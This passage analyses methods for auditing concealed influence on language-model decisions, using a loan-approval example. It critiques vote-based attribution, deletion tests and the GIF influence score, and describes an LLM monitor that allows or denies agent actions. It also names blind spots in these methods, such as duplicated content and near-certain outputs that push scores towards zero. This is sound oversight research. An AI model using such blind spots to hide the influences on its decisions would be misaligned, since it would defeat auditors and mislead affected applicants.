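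Neither result applies straightforwardly to concealed influence. To decide which inputs a model had used, Xu and colleagues had three language models read the prompt and the output and vote on whether the output visibly reflected each input. If a loan letter discussed only debt, these voters would probably say that the note had no effect. A method trained on their votes therefore learns to find influences that are already visible in the output.

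Xu and colleagues also find that testing an input by deleting it can miss the input's influence if the same content appears elsewhere in the prompt. With two extra copies, the deletion test ranked a used input above an unrelated one 54 to 69 percent of the time, down from at least 93 percent. An auditor who removes the note from a loan file should therefore check whether the bank's correspondence repeats it.

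### As a definition of concealed influence

The applicant wants to know what would have happened without the note. GIF instead estimates the effect of adding slight noise to the numbers that represent the note. The noisy embeddings generally do not correspond to any words, let alone to a file with the note removed. In the running example, GIF uses the approval probability of 0.7 with the note and the slopes around it, but not the probability of 0.5 without the note. Two models with identical slopes could have quite different approval rates without the note.

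A high score does not establish influence in this sense either. A model might respond to noise around the word "customer" and still give almost the same decisions for "customer" and "non-customer", because its response rises and then falls back between the two.

The GIF score also depends on which output token is measured, because GIF holds fixed everything except the chosen passage, including the words the model has already written. If the model writes "debt acceptable" and then "approve", the explanation has already settled the decision, so the flow from the note to "approve" is close to zero. The note's influence appears earlier, at "acceptable". An auditor could add up the scores over the whole letter, but the total would include effects on greetings and phrasing that are irrelevant to the decision.

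Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether that influence had been disclosed. The applicant's debts should score highly in a loan decision, and the note would have the same score whether or not the lender had announced its preference. Štorek and colleagues accept that identifying harmful flows requires a separate judgment. In their system, another language model receives the highest-scoring passages, the user's request and the proposed action, then allows or denies the action. For a lender, that model would also need the disclosed account and would have to decide whether the account permits each passage to influence the decision.

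GIF seems more useful for choosing what to test. It ranks every passage in the file, including ones nobody suspected. An auditor could take the top passages, remove each in turn and compare approval rates, which would measure the effect the applicant cares about. This would not find every factor, because when a hidden phrase makes the model deny an application with near certainty, that confidence can push the phrase's score towards zero.
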